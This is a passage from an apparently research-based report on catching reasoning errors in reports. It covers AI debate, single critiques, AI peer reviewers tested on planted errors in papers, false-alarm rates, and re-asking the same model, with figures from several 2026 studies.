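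Some legal requirements do work like concepts. A statement counts as a sworn declaration only if its author signed it under penalty of perjury and has personal knowledge of the records. Calling an unsigned letter a sworn declaration would be a fluent category error, and the tool's questions should expose it, but no case in the study had that defect. Proof of every change in the debt's ownership was the requirement that needed the most reasoning. Six cases lacked this proof, and students caught half of them whether or not they used the tool.

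The students without the tool also had the list of requirements, which may have helped them. In a sample of 92 requests, the court had refused none on these grounds, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. But the students had more time than court staff, who spend about four minutes on a case, so the study can't show how much of the students' advantage came from the list.

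### Debate and critique

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. A debate about the jar report would give one side a reason to point out that the 60% is not a market share. An investor who would not have thought of this objection might still recognise that it is valid.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported early research. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic.

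Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, though people still chose the wrong statement after more than 40% of the debates. In another group, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Only the first change is statistically significant. That alone doesn't prove that debate works better than a single adviser, but the changes differ by nearly 19 percentage points, so the result is promising.

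Some participants answered a related question instead of the one debated. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be chance. If learning from a debate doesn't carry over to related questions, a debate about one sentence on market concentration might not help a reviewer notice the same mistake in the next report.

When AI models acted as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell with debate, from 85.3% to 79.0%, but not by a statistically significant amount.

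Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge. In their version, a strong model answers a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the answer, and a weaker model decides whether the answer is right. They compared this with letting the strong model defend its answer unopposed.

The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often with the critic, and rejected right answers about as often as without it. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked much less for itself once it could read the critic's opinion. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a critic could plausibly fail to help human reviewers under the same two conditions.

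Later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit. The method therefore takes little enough work to use on a report's main conclusions. A critique of the jar sentence would be easy to check, since the reviewer only has to look at what the 60% is a share of.

Debate did less well in the experiments by Jain and colleagues. People who saw the checker argue both for and against a sentence's accuracy did about as well as people with no help, and significantly worse than people who saw only the quotations. The sentences were factual claims, and a good source may be more useful than a good argument for checking those. Arguments might be more useful for catching a misapplied concept, because a critic can raise an objection that no source contains, but nobody appears to have tested debate on such errors.

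### AI systems as reviewers

An organisation could also have AI systems look for the errors. Litvak (2026, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. GPT-5.5 found the most errors, 71, and the weakest system found 30. Together, the systems found 93.

The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, which a careful reader would expect to find. The bottle-cap report has a similar gap, as it never gives the competing firms' market shares. But it also contains a false sentence that a system could flag, so its error may be easier to catch than a pure omission.

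The 71% depends on how hard the errors were. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly all of the errors, so he replaced it with a harder one. The errors included mistakes in causal inference and measures that don't capture what they are meant to, but the overall scores combine these with simpler mistakes. One of the commercial tools, Refine.ink, was among the best at finding statistical errors but among the worst on causal inference.

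GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers to find its 71 errors, and Litvak did not check whether the other comments were false alarms. Some were probably right, since the original papers had faults of their own. A person would still have had to sort through about 50 comments per paper.

#### Detection by type of error

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers. They tested twelve systems, including their own, Skepthical, which runs calculations and reads the papers a manuscript cites. The table compares Skepthical with GPT-5.5, which worked from detailed written instructions.

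| Type of error | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, machine learning | Skepthical, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 18% | 47% | 58% | 53% |
| Numbers | 80% | 80% | 91% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 74% | 91% | 78% |
| General | 73% | 82% | 84% | 84% |

Errors in citations, such as reversing what a cited paper concluded, were the hardest to find. Skepthical had an advantage in astrophysics because it opened the cited papers every time. Claude Code, an AI agent, could have downloaded them but never did in the astrophysics runs. In machine learning, the models seem to have memorized enough of the literature to catch many of these errors without opening the papers.

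None of the four error types covers misapplied concepts. The researchers chose errors that a checker could locate and confirm objectively, and left out questions of interpretation. A system could score well on this test and still miss a misapplied concept, such as a market index calculated from customers' shares.

The researchers also ran every system on clean copies of the papers. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the astrophysics papers, and AI judges found three of them (2.8%) clearly false. For most other systems, the rate was below 10%. Flags about mathematics were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

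These percentages are shares of the flags, while the false-alarm rate in the spot-check correction is a share of the correct statements. If the 15 astrophysics papers contained 3,000 correct statements, Skepthical's three false flags would give a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. An organisation that entered 2.8% in the formula instead would get the wrong prevalence.

Detailed instructions raised Claude Code's detection rate in astrophysics from 28.8% to 61.0%, with the same model and tools. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, a short instruction to cross-check claims raised the detection rate of two older models from 12.1% to 22.2%. Under the ordinary prompt, neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a sentence saying that accuracy fell when the paper's tables showed it rising. An instruction to check what each key term's definition requires might also help models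 catch misapplied concepts, but these experiments didn't include one.

#### Reversed causes

In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) test for errors that are closer to the misuse of a concept. Their system keeps a log of a paper's claims and the evidence for each, and updates it while reading. They tested it on 115 AI papers, each with one planted error of logic. Its reviews mentioned 27% of the errors, compared with 21% for the best of the other systems.

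The researchers then examined 50 cases in which ProReviewer had missed an altered finding. In 12, the alteration reversed a causal claim, changing "A causes B" to "B causes A". ProReviewer mentioned only three of these reversals, and only vaguely. Because all 50 cases were misses, the figures do not show how often ProReviewer catches such reversals.

A reversed causal claim uses "cause" in its ordinary sense but names the effect as the cause. Both directions can sound plausible. A sales tool might make firms grow, and growing firms might buy more tools. To tell which direction a study supports, a reviewer has to consider how the study was done, for instance whether the researchers decided who got the tool. Okumura's one-line reminder about causal relationships might prompt a system to check this, but Fang and colleagues did not test such a reminder.

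ProReviewer also recorded some inconsistencies in its log but did not mention them in its review. This accounted for 44% of 50 missed errors in papers' conclusions. An organisation using such a system would benefit from reading the log as well as the review.

Fang and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the planted-error test. In a separate check of 30 papers, people found that 12.8% of the log entries cited in the reviews misrepresented the paper, usually because ProReviewer had misread a table or added an explanation that wasn't in the paper.

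#### Unfamiliar conventions

A system that doesn't know a field's conventions may mistake correct uses of concepts for errors. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and three AI systems. GPT-5.2's criticisms passed a combined measure of correctness, importance and supporting evidence 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer.

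The AI systems nevertheless made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewers. One of the three main reasons was poor knowledge of the standard methods of particular subfields. A system that applies only the general meaning of a term may flag an error when specialists use the term correctly in a narrower sense. Supplying the source's own definitions, which helped in Wu and Xiao's tests, could prevent some of these incorrect criticisms if the subfield's conventions are written down.

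#### A collection of marked errors

To test whether reviewers can find errors in reasoning, researchers need long answers in which experts have already located the mistakes. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five sets of such answers, in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Each set includes both solutions that experts confirmed as correct and solutions in which they marked specific errors. Researchers need the correct solutions too, so they can measure how often reviewers report errors that aren't there.

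Researchers could use the collection to test the third premise directly. Experts would first use the two-step test to separate misapplied concepts from slips and wrong facts among the marked errors. Reviewers would then read the solutions without the marks, and the researchers would compare how often they caught each kind of error. The result would apply only to worked solutions in these five fields, so business reports would need a separate test.

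### Asking the same model again

Asking a model the same question several times can reveal errors that it makes only occasionally. If a model has a 20% chance of making a certain mistake each time, independently of its other attempts, the mistake will appear in a majority of five answers only about 6% of the time. But if the chance is 80%, the mistake will appear in a majority about 94% of the time, and a reviewer who sees the answers agree will be more confident in it.

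A misunderstood concept may well behave like the second case, since the model often kept making the same mistake when Wu and Xiao questioned it repeatedly. Litvak also ran the general-purpose models three times on each paper, and the extra runs found no further errors.

Jain and colleagues had more success, since their checker was usually more accurate when its 50 runs agreed. But their figures imply that the checker misjudged about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and that more than 62% of its runs agreed on about 125 of those. If people had reviewed only the sentences with less agreement, they would have missed more than half of the checker's mistakes.

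Adding different systems works better, as the rise from 71 to 93 errors found in Litvak's test shows. But a second AI reviewer is more likely than a second person to repeat the first one's criticisms. Kim and colleagues found that 21% of criticisms overlapped between pairs of AI reviewers, compared with 3% between pairs of human reviewers. If two systems make the same mistake about a concept, both will approve the error.

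Combining systems also increases false alarms. If three systems each wrongly flag 5% of correct statements, independently of one another, together they will flag about 14%. In a set of reports with 1,000 correct statements, someone would have to examine and dismiss about 143 of them.
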